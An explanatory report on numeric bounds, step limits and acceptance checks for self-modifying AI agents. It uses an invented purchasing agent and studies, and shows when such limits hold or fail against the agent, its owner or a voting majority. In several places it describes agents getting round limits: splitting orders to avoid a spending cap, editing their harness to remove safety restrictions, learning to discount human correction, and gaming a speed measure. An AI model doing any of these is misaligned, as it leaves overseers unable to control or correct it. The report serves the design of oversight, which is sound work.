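# Fixed Bounds and Rate Limits on Self-Modifying AI Systems: Enforcement and Resistance to Majority Control

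## Self-adjusting AI systems, numeric limits and the parties that control them

A self-modifying AI system changes the settings, code, memory or weights (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts) that govern its own later behaviour. Examples include an assistant that rewrites its standing instructions after a failed task and a purchasing program that changes its own spending cap. Engineers build such systems because a program that nobody updates gets worse at its job as the job changes. However, the system may change itself in ways its operators would never have approved, perhaps in steps too small or too quick for anyone to notice.

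One proposal for controlling self-adjusting AI systems is for the designer to set a minimum and maximum value for each setting, and to limit how far and how often the setting can change within that range. Most evidence of how such limits work in practice comes from automated financial systems and blockchain networks, with much less from AI agents. How useful the limits are depends on whether anyone can enforce them and which parties cannot override them.

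### What counts as a system changing itself

Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, defines self-modification as a change in how a system functions that results from the system's own operation, not solely from outside intervention. Whether a change qualifies depends on where the observer draws the system's boundary. If a separate training program alters a model, the change counts as self-modification only when the boundary includes both the model and the training program. Koch asks anyone who claims self-modification to name the unit they mean. For a designer of limits, the sensible unit is probably everything that runs without a person in the loop, since a limit on the model alone would not cover a training program that runs every night.

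Self-adjusting systems described in 2026 differ a good deal in what they change. *Mi-Memory* (2026), a memory framework for personal assistants, tunes its own prompts, its routing rules and its numeric thresholds for retrieving a stored memory. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent that rewrites its own prompts, tools, skills and memory but cannot write to its core program. The agent runs on commercial language models and does not change their weights.

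*MetaClaw* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that changes both its instructions and its model's weights. When the agent fails at a task, a language model reads the record of the failure and writes a new instruction, such as to verify a file path before reading the file, which can be added to the agent's prompt immediately. Once enough suitable records have accumulated, the system also updates the weights by reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outcomes). A scheduler restricts these updates to times when the user is away, which it identifies from the user's configured sleeping hours, thirty minutes without keyboard or mouse input, or a meeting in the calendar. On the developers' own benchmark of simulated workdays, the full system raised the accuracy of the model Kimi-K2.5 from 21.4 to 40.6 percent.

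In *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026) call the software around a model (the prompts, memory, workflows, tools and control code) its harness. They study changes to the harness with the weights held constant. One of their reasons, which bears directly on oversight, is that a person can read and compare versions of instructions and code, whereas tracing a difference in behaviour to a difference in weights may take controlled experiments. They count only changes that persist, meaning that a later run loads them. Adding lines to a log under a fixed rule does not qualify.

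OpenClaw, an open-source platform for running AI agents through messaging channels, provides a very plain example of self-modification. Its template for an agent's file of standing instructions includes the sentence "This file is yours to evolve" and a request to tell the user about any change. Because the agent reads the file at the start of each session, its edits affect its behaviour in later sessions without changing the model's weights.

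### The terms, on an invented example

A hypothetical AI purchasing agent buys supplies for ten firms. It may spend up to a cap without a person's approval, and it adjusts that cap itself. If too many routine orders are waiting for a signature, it proposes a higher cap. The cap is now $1,000 and must always stay between $100 and $5,000. Each increase may be at most 10 percent, and increases must be at least 14 days apart. The firms govern the agent with one vote each.

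The cap is a *parameter*, a single adjustable number. The figures 100 and 5,000 are its *fixed bounds*, the lowest and highest values it may take under the ordinary procedure for changes. The values between them are the *range*. The 10 percent is a *step limit*, the largest change allowed in one adjustment, and the 14 days are a *minimum interval*, the shortest time allowed between two adjustments. A *rate limit* is a step limit, a minimum interval, or both. A *loosening* change gives the system more room to act, and a *tightening* change gives it less. The example puts a rate limit on loosening only, so the agent may cut its cap from 1,000 to 100 dollars in one move but may not raise it back in one move.

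An *acceptance check* is the procedure that compares a proposed change with the limits and accepts or rejects it. If the agent proposes 1,150 dollars, the check rejects the proposal because the increase is 15 percent. If the agent proposes 1,100 dollars nine days after the last increase, the check rejects it as too soon. The check accepts 1,100 dollars on day fourteen, and two weeks later the agent may raise the amount to 1,210 dollars.

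Limits on the size of each step do not stop a system from moving steadily in one direction until it reaches its fixed bound. *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (2026), a study of language models in financial decisions, proposes also capping the total of all changes across many rounds with a "drift budget". It mentions preliminary figures in which the safeguards rejected half of the proposed changes and no adopted change broke a rule. These figures are weak evidence, since the paper itself calls the scheme theoretical and in need of a dedicated study.

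The last term is the *amendment rule*, the procedure for changing the limits themselves. *Mi-Memory* has something close to one. Its automatic tuning cannot remove the evaluator or the acceptance policy. A separate process with human review takes over when an improvement would require changing a locked field, or when the same class of proposal is repeatedly blocked. Repeated blocks may be a sign that the limit is in the wrong place, but the second trigger is somewhat suspect because it also gives a system that keeps pushing at a limit a regular way to get it reconsidered.

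### What may change, and how a change gets in

Wei and colleagues separate the target of an update (what a revision may alter) from the mechanisms that propose and admit it. The distinction is useful outside their subject too, including for numeric limits. A range defines which values a cap can take, and the acceptance check controls how a new value gets in. Either can fail even if the other is sound. A carefully chosen ceiling of 5,000 dollars does nothing if the agent can write a new cap directly into the configuration file, and the strictest check doesn't help if someone set the ceiling at a million dollars.

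The closest thing to the numeric proposal in working code is a simulation testbed that Ma and Wu (2026), in *Guardrailed Meta-Agent Loops*, built around a simulated shirt-folding robot. A planning program manages the robot's training and may adjust seven numeric settings, such as a multiplier on the learning rate. It never supplies a number. It picks an item from a catalogue, and the surrounding code works out the new settings:

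θ′ = clip(θ + Δ(f))

Here θ stands for the current settings, f for the item picked, and Δ(f) for the change the code attaches to that item. The function "clip" moves any value outside its range to the nearest bound. The planner may merge at most two items in a round, and one during an idle period. In the purchasing example, the agent could choose to raise the cap, but the code would fix the size of the increase.

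The simulated robot reached its target success rate of 95 percent in all 50 runs when these bounded changes were available after each round, and in no runs without them. Ma and Wu say they calibrated the simulator so that the permitted changes could achieve this rate. The result therefore shows that tight limits can leave room for useful adaptation, but not how much room they would leave in a real deployment.

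Acceptance checks also apply to non-numeric edits. In *EMMA* (2026), a system that stores lessons for groups of cooperating agents, program code applies a proposed edit only if it passes certain guards. The memory must stay within fixed size limits, a change to a prompt must keep most of the existing prompt, and no level of the memory may be edited in more than two consecutive failed revisions. The guards depend on the memory, the task and the revision history, not on which language model proposed the edit, so a stronger model can choose better edits but is held to the same size limits.

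A different approach is to admit a change on its merits, and Wei and colleagues work out what a statistical test of merit would require. The tester runs the old and new versions on m fresh tasks, scores each result as a loss between 0 and 1, and accepts the new version only if the measured change in average loss, plus a safety margin, is below zero. The margin is √(2 ln(KT/δ)/m), where K is the number of candidates per round, T is the number of rounds, and δ is the tolerated probability that any of the comparisons is misleading. With five candidates per round, twenty rounds, a 5 percent tolerance and 1,000 fresh tasks every round, the margin is about 0.12. The new version's measured average loss would have to be lower than the old version's by more than that, and many real improvements are smaller.

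Enforcing a numeric limit takes a few comparisons and a clock. This simplicity is a large part of its appeal, but if a system raises a cap from 1,000 to 1,100 dollars, passing the check is no evidence that the new cap is better.

### Three parties a limit may have to withstand

A limit may have to hold against the AI system, the owner of the machines it runs on, or a coalition with a majority of votes over it. The owner and the coalition are both possible *controlling parties*, meaning anyone who can alter the limits or the check.

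The AI system is the easiest of the three to constrain, at least in principle, because it can reach its own parameters only through the interfaces its builders gave it. Ma and Wu tested the filter on their interface with 176 cases, most of which tried to get a protected field past it by changing capitalisation or nesting, and the filter handled every case as specified. They also state that these checks do not constrain a privileged process with access to the file system. Their testbed links its records with hashes, short fingerprints computed from the contents, so that a change to a single record can be detected. However, the owner of the machine can rewrite the entire history and recompute every hash, and the change would then go undetected.

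OpenClaw's product documentation page *Rate limiting* lists a limit of 30 administrative writes per 60 seconds for each type of request, including configuration changes, and a 30-second pause between restarts. It describes the write limit as "not a security boundary" because the callers already hold administrator rights. The limit is meant to stop a runaway program from rapidly repeating resource-intensive operations. The counters are kept in the running process's memory, so replacing the process clears them, and a 14-day interval kept in the same way would end at the next restart.

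Owners use this freedom, often for good reasons. Ganesan reports fixing bugs in the core program, which his agent could not change. He also reports adding search strategies by hand three times, which counted as changes to the core under the project's rules. He had intended the limit to apply only to the agent.

An owner can also use one setting to let the agent make permitted changes to its configuration without human approval. According to OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions*, the agent's built-in tool for the control program cannot write configuration, so the agent has to request lasting changes through a delegation tool. In restricted runs, a person must approve these requests. If the owner has granted full access, permitted changes go through with no approval prompt.

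A voting coalition can change a limit through the amendment rule, without a password or access to the server. Suppose that the rule in the purchasing example is a simple majority, and six of the ten firms vote to raise the ceiling from 5,000 dollars to 50,000. The acceptance check then compares proposals with the new ceiling and eventually accepts increases that it would have rejected the week before. The check is working correctly, so neither a filter on the agent's outputs nor a fingerprint on the records would detect a fault. The old ceiling was fixed only under the ordinary procedure for changes, and a vote to amend is a different procedure. The other four firms' protection depends on how many votes the amendment rule requires, how long it makes everyone wait, and whether it puts some limits beyond any vote.

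Protecting a limit against one party does not protect it against another. A rule requiring nine votes out of ten would not stop a system administrator from editing the file. Sharing administrator access makes this problem worse. OpenClaw treats anyone who can modify the host's configuration as a trusted operator, and advises against running one installation for several operators who distrust each other. If all ten firms had administrator access to such an installation, any one of them could change the cap without a vote. To make the votes binding, they would have to put the machine where no single firm can edit its configuration, but whoever runs it for them would then have the owner's powers.

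## What a numeric limit can and cannot cover

The ten firms in the purchasing example put a range and a rate limit on one number, the spending cap. Their agent may also be able to rewrite its instructions, store memories and change its code or weights, all of which affect what it buys. The firms therefore need to list everything the agent can change before they choose any numbers, because the agent may get around the limits on some items by changing one that has no limit.

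### Listing what the system can change

A log of the agent's updates is a poor basis for the list because one update can alter several things. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) recommends breaking each update into the lasting state changes through which it affects behaviour. An update described as "handle late deliveries better" would need three entries if it added a line to the instructions, stored a note about a supplier and raised the cap.

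*SafeEvolve* (2026), a method for making agents safer by learning from their recorded failures, keeps a map of every part of the surrounding software that can affect an agent's behaviour. It revises one part at a time and runs the old and new versions on the same tasks, so developers can attribute any difference in results to that revision.

It also helps to record each item's role. Koch distinguishes local rules, the mechanisms that change rules, and the criteria a system uses to judge revisions. The spending cap is a local rule. The procedure that decides when to propose a higher cap is a mechanism, and the number of complaints that triggers an alert is a criterion. The alert threshold is as easy to bound as the cap, but a mistake there can do more damage because a higher threshold makes every other change look better than it is.

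*Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) describes a system that revises its weights, its surrounding software and its answers together, with tighter restrictions on changes to its evaluation criteria than on other changes. The system may edit only listed components, and it may edit its evaluator only when the evaluator's judgments do not match real-world results. Because the list specifies what is permitted, a component nobody thought of cannot be edited.

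For the purchasing agent, the sorted list might look like this.

| What the agent can change | What a number can limit | What the number leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Spending cap, alert threshold, daily order budget | The value, the size of each step, the timing | Whether the value is a good one |
| Standing instructions | Length, number of edits per week | What the instructions tell the agent to do |
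| Memory | Number of entries, how long they last | How strongly an entry affects a later decision |
| Code and tools | Running time, number of tools | What the code does |
| Weights | Size and number of updates | Which behaviours change |

A designer can find a number to limit in every row. Below the first row, though, the number measures the amount of change and is a poor measure of its effect. Replacing "always" with "never" in "always ask a person before paying a new supplier" reverses the rule with a one-word edit. The guard in *EMMA*, which requires an edit to keep most of the existing prompt, would allow that edit.

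### Why restoring the old value may not undo the change

The rows also differ in how easily people can see and reverse a change. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) divides an agent into five layers: the weights from its initial training, the later training that sets its defaults and refusals, its written description of itself, its memory, and any changes it makes to its own weights while in use. The written description is easier to inspect than the weights, as Wei and colleagues point out about instructions, and it is the easiest layer to restore. Memory falls in between, because people can read an entry without knowing how strongly it will affect later decisions.

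Tallam combines four properties into a rough score for how hard a layer is to oversee:

g = μ · c · (1 − r) / (o + ε)

Here μ is how often the layer changes, c is how strongly it affects the rest of the system, r is how easily people can reverse a change, and o is how well they can observe it. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. With illustrative values, which Tallam does not claim to have measured, the written description scores 0.02, memory 0.61 and self-made weight changes 0.90, even though the description changes most often. In the formula, a rate limit lowers μ and leaves the other three variables unchanged. Halving the rate at which memory changes would lower its score to about 0.30, still more than ten times that of the written description.

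Changes are hard to reverse because the layers affect each other. Tallam gave a GPT-4.1-mini agent a description of itself as careful, replaced it with one as decisive, and let the agent store memories of users who wanted quick answers. Tallam then restored the careful description but left the memories in place. Another model rated the agent's decisiveness on five tasks, using a seven-point scale. The agent's score started at 2.0, rose to 7.0 after the edit, and fell only to 5.4 after the restoration, so 3.4 points of the 5.0-point increase remained, or 68 percent.

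This is weak evidence about the edit itself, because the stored memories contained requests for speed and might have had the same effect without any edit. No run collected the same memories under the careful description. A follow-up with two small models from different providers used memories unrelated to the tasks and measured how far the answers differed from the original ones. Restoring the description again left most of the difference in place (78 and 80 percent on the measure Tallam trusts more). But no condition both restored the description and cleared the memory, and Tallam acknowledges that any extra text in the prompt could have produced the result.

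Even so, the mechanism is plausible enough to plan for. Suppose the purchasing agent's cap stood at 5,000 dollars for three months before the firms cut it back to 1,000. The agent would still have the notes it stored about large orders and the instructions it wrote for placing them. To return it to its earlier state, the firms would have to restore its memory and instructions from copies made on the same date. Tallam recommends reviewing a system at the pace of the deepest layer that is changing. Reviewing the cap every two weeks does not meet that standard if the memory changes every hour.

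### Small changes in weights

Because weights are numbers, a step limit can cap how far they move, but that distance is a poor guide to how much the model's behavior changes. Suppose a model approves an order when its score exceeds 0.5, and it gives a whole class of orders a score of 0.499. A tiny adjustment to the weights could then turn all of those refusals into approvals. Large movements can also be harmless. In some simple networks, an engineer can double every weight in one layer and halve those in the next without changing any output.

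A step limit on weights therefore bounds behaviour only if someone knows how much behaviour can change per unit of distance the weights move. The largest such ratio is the Lipschitz constant, L, so behaviour changes by at most L times the distance. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) gives a worst-case value of L for four language-model architectures in which training changes only adapters, small sets of added weights. The region certified by the formula has room for about two ordinary update steps for an architecture the size of Qwen-7B, a model with about seven billion weights, and about eleven for a two-layer toy model. Beyond that region a model may still behave properly, but the formula no longer guarantees it.

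Random weight changes appear to be much less dangerous than the worst case. Scrivens moved the adapter weights of GPT-2, a small older model, in random directions by up to half their overall magnitude. All 50 altered models stayed "safe", meaning that their perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) remained below twice its original value. Eight of 100 larger changes failed this test. The test is mild, however, because training doesn't change weights at random, and average perplexity on ordinary text would barely change if a model developed a habit of approving one supplier's invoices.

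Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, offer a limit on weight changes with a theorem behind it. They cap the sum of all the step sizes in training, much as a drift budget caps total change. Under certain smoothness conditions, the expected gap between a model's results on its training data and on new data is then at most

(2LG/m) · M · e^(βM)

where M is the sum of the steps, m is the number of training examples, and L, G and β describe how sharply the model's loss can vary with its weights. The cap protects against overfitting, which means learning the quirks of the training data. It does not stop a model from learning something unwanted that generalises well. The theorem also excludes training schedules that react sensitively to the training data, and a system that adjusts its own training is quite likely to use one.

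### Getting the same effect through an unlimited item

Suppose the purchasing agent's score depends on how quickly orders go out, and its cap has reached the $5,000 ceiling. A $12,000 order must now wait for a signature, unless the agent splits it into three orders of $4,000. Splitting the order doesn't change the cap, so the acceptance check has nothing to reject. The agent could start splitting orders because of a stored note that a supplier accepts part-orders, a line in its instructions, a new tool or an update to its weights.

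Tallam expects this kind of substitution wherever people watch some layers more closely than others. Optimisation will tend to shift to a less visible layer if the same result is easier to reach there. The agent need not intend to deceive anyone, since a process that keeps whatever scores well will keep order-splitting if it scores well. Tallam supports this with reasoning and an analogy to Goodhart's law (a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure), but does not estimate how often it happens.

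*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) warns that an agent able to edit the software around its model may remove safety restrictions written in that software. Such an agent could therefore directly remove a numeric limit stored there.

One remedy is to limit the result as well as the setting. If the firms' bank refuses to pay out more than 40,000 dollars a month on the agent's orders, splitting an order does not get around that limit, whichever layer the habit of splitting came from. A payment limit also has gaps, since it would not catch a three-year contract whose first invoice arrives next quarter. The other remedy is to stop the agent from changing anything that lacks a meaningful limit. This prevents some adaptation, and *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* acknowledges that its restrictions can reject useful modifications.

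### A limit on what a learner can become

Limits on separate items may fail to limit the system as a whole, and Wang and colleagues prove a version of this for systems that learn from examples. They begin with a standard question in learning theory, which is how many examples a learner needs before the rule it picks from a family of rules is, with high probability, nearly as good as the best rule in that family. The family is *learnable* if some finite number of examples is enough whatever source the examples come from.

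Learnability depends on the family's capacity. A common measure of capacity, the VC dimension, is the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. The family "flag every order above some amount" has a VC dimension of 1 because it can flag or pass any single order but cannot flag the smaller of two orders while passing the larger. A family with an infinite VC dimension can match any labels on samples of any size, so a good match to past data is no evidence that the chosen rule will get the next case right.

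A self-modifying learner can change the family as well as the rule. Wang and colleagues consider the collection of every rule in every family that the system could reach under its own procedure for accepting changes. They prove that this collection is learnable if and only if its VC dimension stays below some fixed number K. When it does, a standard bound on the gap between measured and true error covers every reachable rule at once, including the one the system ends up with. Without such a limit, no sample size is large enough for every source of examples.

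Capping the capacity of each family separately is not enough. A family that contains exactly one rule has a capacity of zero, yet a system that can move among all such families can reach every possible rule. A step limit without a fixed bound has a similar problem, because small moves can add up to unlimited change. In the paper's example, a classifier draws its boundary with a polynomial and raises the degree by one whenever this improves its score. Each increase looks justified by the evidence. A cap on the degree bounds the capacity of the whole collection, which could otherwise grow forever.

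The theorem assumes that examples are drawn independently from one unchanging source, that losses lie between 0 and 1, and that the system makes one kind of change at a time. Real agents often violate these assumptions. A purchasing agent, for instance, changes its own source of examples when its orders affect the prices it learns from. For a system that changes its code, memory and training method together, Wang and colleagues say that the cap must cover everything the combined changes can reach, and that separate caps are sufficient only if they imply a joint one.

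Their *Two-Gate* rule turns the theorem into an acceptance check. Before looking at the validation data (examples kept out of training), the designer fixes a reference family with a capacity of at most K. The check then accepts a change only if it passes both gates:

- The new family lies entirely inside the reference family.
- The new rule's error on the validation data is lower than the old rule's by at least 2ε + τ.

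Here ε is the largest likely gap between measured and true error for any rule in the reference family. The margin includes ε twice because the old rule may look worse than it is and the new one better. The remaining τ is the real improvement the designer requires. With high probability, every accepted change then lowers the true error by at least τ. This probability does not fall with more changes, because a single guarantee covers the entire reference family.

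ε is roughly √((K + ln(1/δ))/n), where n is the number of validation examples and δ is the tolerated chance of failure. If K is 10, n is 10,000, δ is 5 percent and the formula's unspecified constant is 1, then ε is about 0.036. With τ at 0.01, a rule with a measured error of 20 percent can be replaced only by one with a measured error below about 12 percent. If K were 1,000, the required improvement would be about 64 percentage points, and no change could pass. Wang and colleagues note that modern neural networks often do far better than such worst-case formulas predict, so this requirement may block many changes that would have worked.

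The rule also eventually stops the system from changing. If the true error starts at 20 percent and the best rule in the reference family has an error of 5 percent, a τ of 1 percentage point allows at most 15 accepted changes. After that, the system cannot improve further under this check unless the designer lowers τ or enlarges the family.

A numeric cap on capacity can limit changes to code or memory, which an ordinary range cannot describe. However, capacity can be hard to compute. The degree is enough to compute it for a polynomial classifier, but an agent that writes its own tools and instructions has no comparable figure. Wang and colleagues leave open how to find estimates that stay valid when changes combine. The guarantee also lapses if the system can weaken the gates. A capacity cap does not test for harm, because even a family with a VC dimension of 1 can include the rule "approve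 everything".

A later position paper, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026), suggests that designers may also need a lower limit. It describes a learner that receives both task reward and human correction, and gradually gives less weight to correction. The learner continues to perform well, so tests of its current behaviour don't detect the problem, but the same amount of correction changes it less and less. If that weight is an explicit setting, a fixed lower bound would stop this decline. However, the learner could also become less sensitive to correction through changes in what it can represent, which a bound on the weight would not prevent.

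### How small error rates add up

A range check can verify without error that a cap is within its allowed range. A check on new instructions, code or weights has to judge whether the change is safe, and it will sometimes be wrong. Suppose that every change the agent proposes is unsafe, that the check wrongly accepts each one with a probability of 1 percent, and that its errors are independent. The chance of at least one unsafe acceptance in n proposals is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ. With daily proposals, or 365 a year, that chance is about 97 percent after one year. With one proposal every 14 days, or 26 a year, it is about 23 percent after one year and reaches 97 percent after 14 years.

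If only one proposal in ten is unsafe, the figures for the first year fall to about 2.6 and 31 percent, but they still climb towards 100 in later years. The risk depends on the number of proposals, however, and a minimum interval between accepted changes does not limit rejected ones. A system that may change only 26 times a year still has up to 365 chances if it may try again every day. The figures also assume independence, which is optimistic when the system can vary a rejected proposal until it finds an unsafe version that the check misses.

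Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) show in *Statistical Gödel Machines* how quickly a weak check fails. They simulated a program that adjusts the precision of a numerical calculation, and ran 2,000 sequences of 40 rounds at each of two accuracy targets. When the program adopted any change that looked better in eight quick trials, it adopted at least one change that brought no improvement in 76.5 percent of the sequences at one target, though some of these changes were neutral rather than harmful.

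Scrivens states what a check would have to achieve to avoid this accumulation. Let δₙ be the false-acceptance rate at step n, the probability that the check accepts a change given that it is unsafe. Let TPRₙ be the true-acceptance rate, the probability that it accepts a change given that it is safe. The two conditions are

Σ δₙ < ∞ and Σ TPRₙ = ∞

The first condition keeps the total expected number of unsafe acceptances finite, however long the system runs. The second excludes a check that stays safe by eventually rejecting everything. A constant 1 percent error rate fails the first, because 0.01 + 0.01 + … grows without end. A rate limit spreads those terms over more years but doesn't shrink them, so the sum is still infinite.

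To meet the first condition the check must become stricter over time, and Scrivens proves that for a large class of checks this violates the second. The central assumption is overlap: judging by the features the check can see, unsafe changes may turn up anywhere that safe ones do. The two distributions must also not differ too much, in a specific technical sense. Under these assumptions,

TPRₙ ≤ C · δₙ^β

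for a constant C and an exponent β between 0 and 1. If δₙ shrinks like 1/nᵖ with p greater than 1, the assumptions allow a choice of β for which pβ is also greater than 1, and the true-acceptance rates then have a finite sum too. Scrivens gives a second proof by a different method. Neither proof covers error rates that shrink more slowly than any such power and still have a finite sum, such as 1/(n ln² n), and in those cases a check may meet both conditions.

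Another result covers every schedule over a limited number of steps. If the features of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves one standard deviation apart, and the false-acceptance rates may add up to 1, the best possible check accepts about 9 of 100 safe proposals, 33 of 10,000 and 87 of a million. The separation may be smaller in practice. Scrivens cites a companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), which reports separations below 0.1 standard deviations in three physical systems. At a separation of 0.09, even the best check that accepts 1 percent of unsafe changes accepts only about 1.3 percent of safe ones, barely more than the 1 percent that random selection at the same rate would accept.

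The impossibility depends on how much evidence the check has about each change. Wu and colleagues let that amount grow. Their check compares each candidate with the current version on fresh examples, and gives the k-th attempt, counting failed ones, an error allowance of δ/[k(k+1)]. These allowances add up to δ over an unlimited number of attempts, because 1/[k(k+1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k+1). With δ at 5 percent, the first attempt has an allowance of 2.5 percent and the 365th about 0.00004 percent.

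The stricter tests need fewer extra comparisons than one might expect. By a formula in the paper, about 8,100 paired comparisons on the first attempt give an 80 percent chance of accepting a true improvement of 5 percentage points. The 365th attempt needs about 20,900. More comparisons separate good candidates from bad ones more sharply, and Scrivens's bound does not apply when the separation can grow without limit. Still, a year of daily attempts requires roughly seven million comparisons. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that the resources needed for verification and evaluation limit how far an agent can reliably improve itself. The guarantee of Wu and colleagues also concerns improvement on a stated measure. If the measure is order speed, a change that splits orders to avoid signatures may pass the tests with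 strong statistical support.

Scrivens's own solution is to accept a change only with a proof that it is safe, which makes every δₙ zero. The demonstration starts with a controller verified to stay at least a distance m from any obstacle in a list of scenarios. If L is the most that the controlled path can shift per unit of change in the weights, then any new weights within a distance m/L of the original are safe in those scenarios. In a test on a controller with 240 weights, all 200 altered versions inside this region were safe. Scrivens reports regions derived by analysis alone for up to 17,408 weights. For GPT-2, L is an estimate, so the guarantee depends on the estimate's accuracy.

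Scrivens presents this as the difference between classifying changes and verifying them. It seems more accurate to say that the overlap assumption fails inside the verified region, because the region contains no unsafe changes to confuse with safe ones. The system can make any number of accepted changes, which satisfies the second condition, but they all keep it within m/L of the starting point. It can go further only after someone verifies a new starting point.

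A fixed range on a single parameter works in the same way. If the firms have examined every cap from 100 to 5,000 dollars and would accept any of them, the check cannot let an unsafe cap through, whether the agent changes the cap 26 or 365 times a year. This holds only while the rest of the system stays the same. An agent that later learns to split orders can spend far more under a 5,000-dollar cap than the firms expected when they approved it.

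## Setting the range, the step and the interval

The designer should choose the bounds first, because a range protects people only if they could tolerate every value inside it. The step limit and the minimum interval determine how quickly the system can reach a bound, so the designer should then set them according to how long people need to react.

### Choosing each bound

The blockchain network Lux provides a worked example. Its validators, who confirm transactions, must lock up a deposit of LUX tokens, called a stake. A software package for the network, documented in pkg.go.dev's *stakingparams* (2026), lets validators vote on six settings within bounds written into the program. The latest version of the surrounding software no longer includes the package, so its numbers show how its developers reasoned, but not how the limits perform in use.

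The developers judged each bound by whether a newcomer anywhere in the world could still take part if a hostile majority pushed the setting as far as the bound allowed. The minimum stake, which starts at 2,000 LUX, may never exceed 100,000. The uptime requirement, the share of time a validator must be online to earn its reward, cannot exceed 95 percent because validators would then lose their rewards through ordinary maintenance. The longest permitted lock-up is one year because the reward formula doesn't cover longer periods.

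One argument in the documentation for the 100,000 LUX figure is that it is only 0.000005 percent of the maximum token supply. This argument is weak because whether a newcomer can afford the stake depends on the price of LUX, and a bound expressed in tokens does not adjust when the price rises.

The ten firms can ask the same question about their purchasing agent. Suppose it places up to 40 orders a month, and the firms could survive losing $200,000 before anyone stepped in. Forty bad orders at $5,000 each would lose that much, so $5,000 is the highest ceiling they can justify. If the agent later places 80 orders a month, the ceiling should fall to $2,500. The lower bound needs a reason too. At a cap of $100, nearly every order would wait for a signature, which would be slow and irritating but not ruinous.

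The firms should choose the ceiling as if the agent will reach it. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) gives the reason in its design for agents that change after deployment. The user sets a fixed ceiling on what the agent may do, and below it the agent can earn more authority through evidence such as passed tests or a low error rate. If the agent can produce that evidence itself, the ceiling is the only guaranteed limit on a manipulated agent.

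Bounds that are each sensible alone can also conflict. In the Lux package, the minimum lock-up can rise to 30 days and the maximum can fall to 7 days, but no stake could satisfy both. The package therefore also checks that no minimum exceeds its maximum. When limits overlap, a simple rule is to apply the strictest. The British Gambling Commission's *Definition of deposit limits in the Remote Gambling and Software Technical Standards* requires this for customers who set several limits on their own deposits. A customer with a daily limit of £10 and a weekly limit of £100 can deposit only £70 a week.

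### How many changes it takes to reach a bound

If each increase multiplies a value by 1 + s, then n increases multiply it by (1 + s)ⁿ. The value reaches its target when start × (1 + s)ⁿ is at least as large as the target. Taking logarithms and rounding up to a whole number of changes gives

n = ceil(ln(target/start) / ln(1 + s))

For a fixed step of size d, the number is

n = ceil((target − start) / d)

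For a value that falls by a proportion s each time, the first formula becomes ceil(ln(start/target) / −ln(1 − s)).

Making n changes takes n − 1 intervals if the first can happen at once, as in the Lux package, and n intervals if it has to wait. Designers should plan for n − 1 in either case, because if a setting has not changed for at least one interval, the waiting period has already passed. The warning time also starts with the first visible change, so a wait before that change helps only if people can see the proposal while it is pending.

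Changes can come much faster in Sky, a blockchain-based lending system that issues USDS, a token meant to stay worth one dollar. Sky's SP-BEAM (Stability Parameter Bounded External Access Module) lets an approved operator change interest rates within limits that token holders set, without a new vote. The April 2025 proposal to start the module (Sky, 2025) gave most of the listed rates a range of 200 to 3,000 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), or 2 to 30 percent. It set the step limit at 400 basis points and the minimum interval at 57,600 seconds, or 16 hours.

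| | Purchasing cap | Lux minimum stake | SP-BEAM rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $1,000 | 2,000 LUX | 200 basis points |
| Upper bound | $5,000 | 100,000 LUX | 3,000 basis points |
| Step limit | 10 percent | 10 percent | 400 basis points |
| Minimum interval | 14 days | 14 days | 16 hours |
| Changes needed | 17 | 42 | 7 |
| Time, if the first change is immediate | 32 weeks | 574 days | 96 hours |
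| Time, if the first change must wait | 34 weeks | 588 days | 112 hours |

For the purchasing cap, ln 5 / ln 1.1 is about 1.609 / 0.0953, or 16.9, so reaching the bound takes 17 increases. The cap stands at $4,595 after 16 increases, and the fixed bound cuts the 17th short. The Lux minimum stake takes about 1.6 years to reach its bound, and the SP-BEAM rate takes four to five days. Four of the rates in the Sky proposal could start from zero and would then need eight changes to reach 30 percent. Starting from a more typical rate makes little difference. A later proposal listed on Goverland, a site that collects governance votes, gives Sky's savings rate as 4.75 percent, from which the operator would still need seven changes.

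Proportional steps compound, so a limit of 10 percent every 14 days allows nearly a twelvefold rise in a year (1.1²⁶ ≈ 11.9, for 26 intervals). Without its upper bound, the firms' cap could rise from $1,000 to about $11,900 in one year and $142,000 in two.

Fixed steps don't compound, but they are large relative to the current value at the bottom of the range. SP-BEAM's first step, from 2 to 6 percent, triples the rate, while its last, from 26 to 30 percent, raises it by about 15 percent. Proportional steps are tiny near the bottom and have no effect at zero. The Lux package allows the uptime requirement to fall to zero in one vote. If the code applies its 10 percent step limit literally, the requirement could then never rise again under the ordinary procedure, because 10 percent of zero is zero. A designer can avoid this by setting a lower bound above zero, or by limiting each step to a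 percentage or a small fixed amount, whichever is larger.

### Comparing warning time with response time

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published definitions for a similar comparison in its guidance on plant fires, NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007). The available time runs from the first cue that operators need to act until the harm occurs if they do nothing. It has to cover the diagnosis time, in which they work out what is wrong and decide what to do, and the implementation time, in which they do it and check that it worked. For a self-modifying system that nobody watches constantly, the time before anyone notices the cue also counts. With T as the minimum interval, the designer needs

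(n − 1) · T > time to notice + time to decide + time to act + margin

The margin allows for conditions that slow people down. The NRC distinguishes a feasible action, which operators can complete in the available time, from a reliable one, which different crews can complete repeatedly under varying conditions. An action that succeeds once in three attempts is feasible but not reliable. The guidance calls for extra time to cover locked doors, stiff valve handles and staff who are on the far side of the plant. It also calls for staff to demonstrate the action regularly, as far as they safely can. The purchasing firms could run a similar test by reducing the cap on a day when the usual administrator is away and timing how long the change takes.

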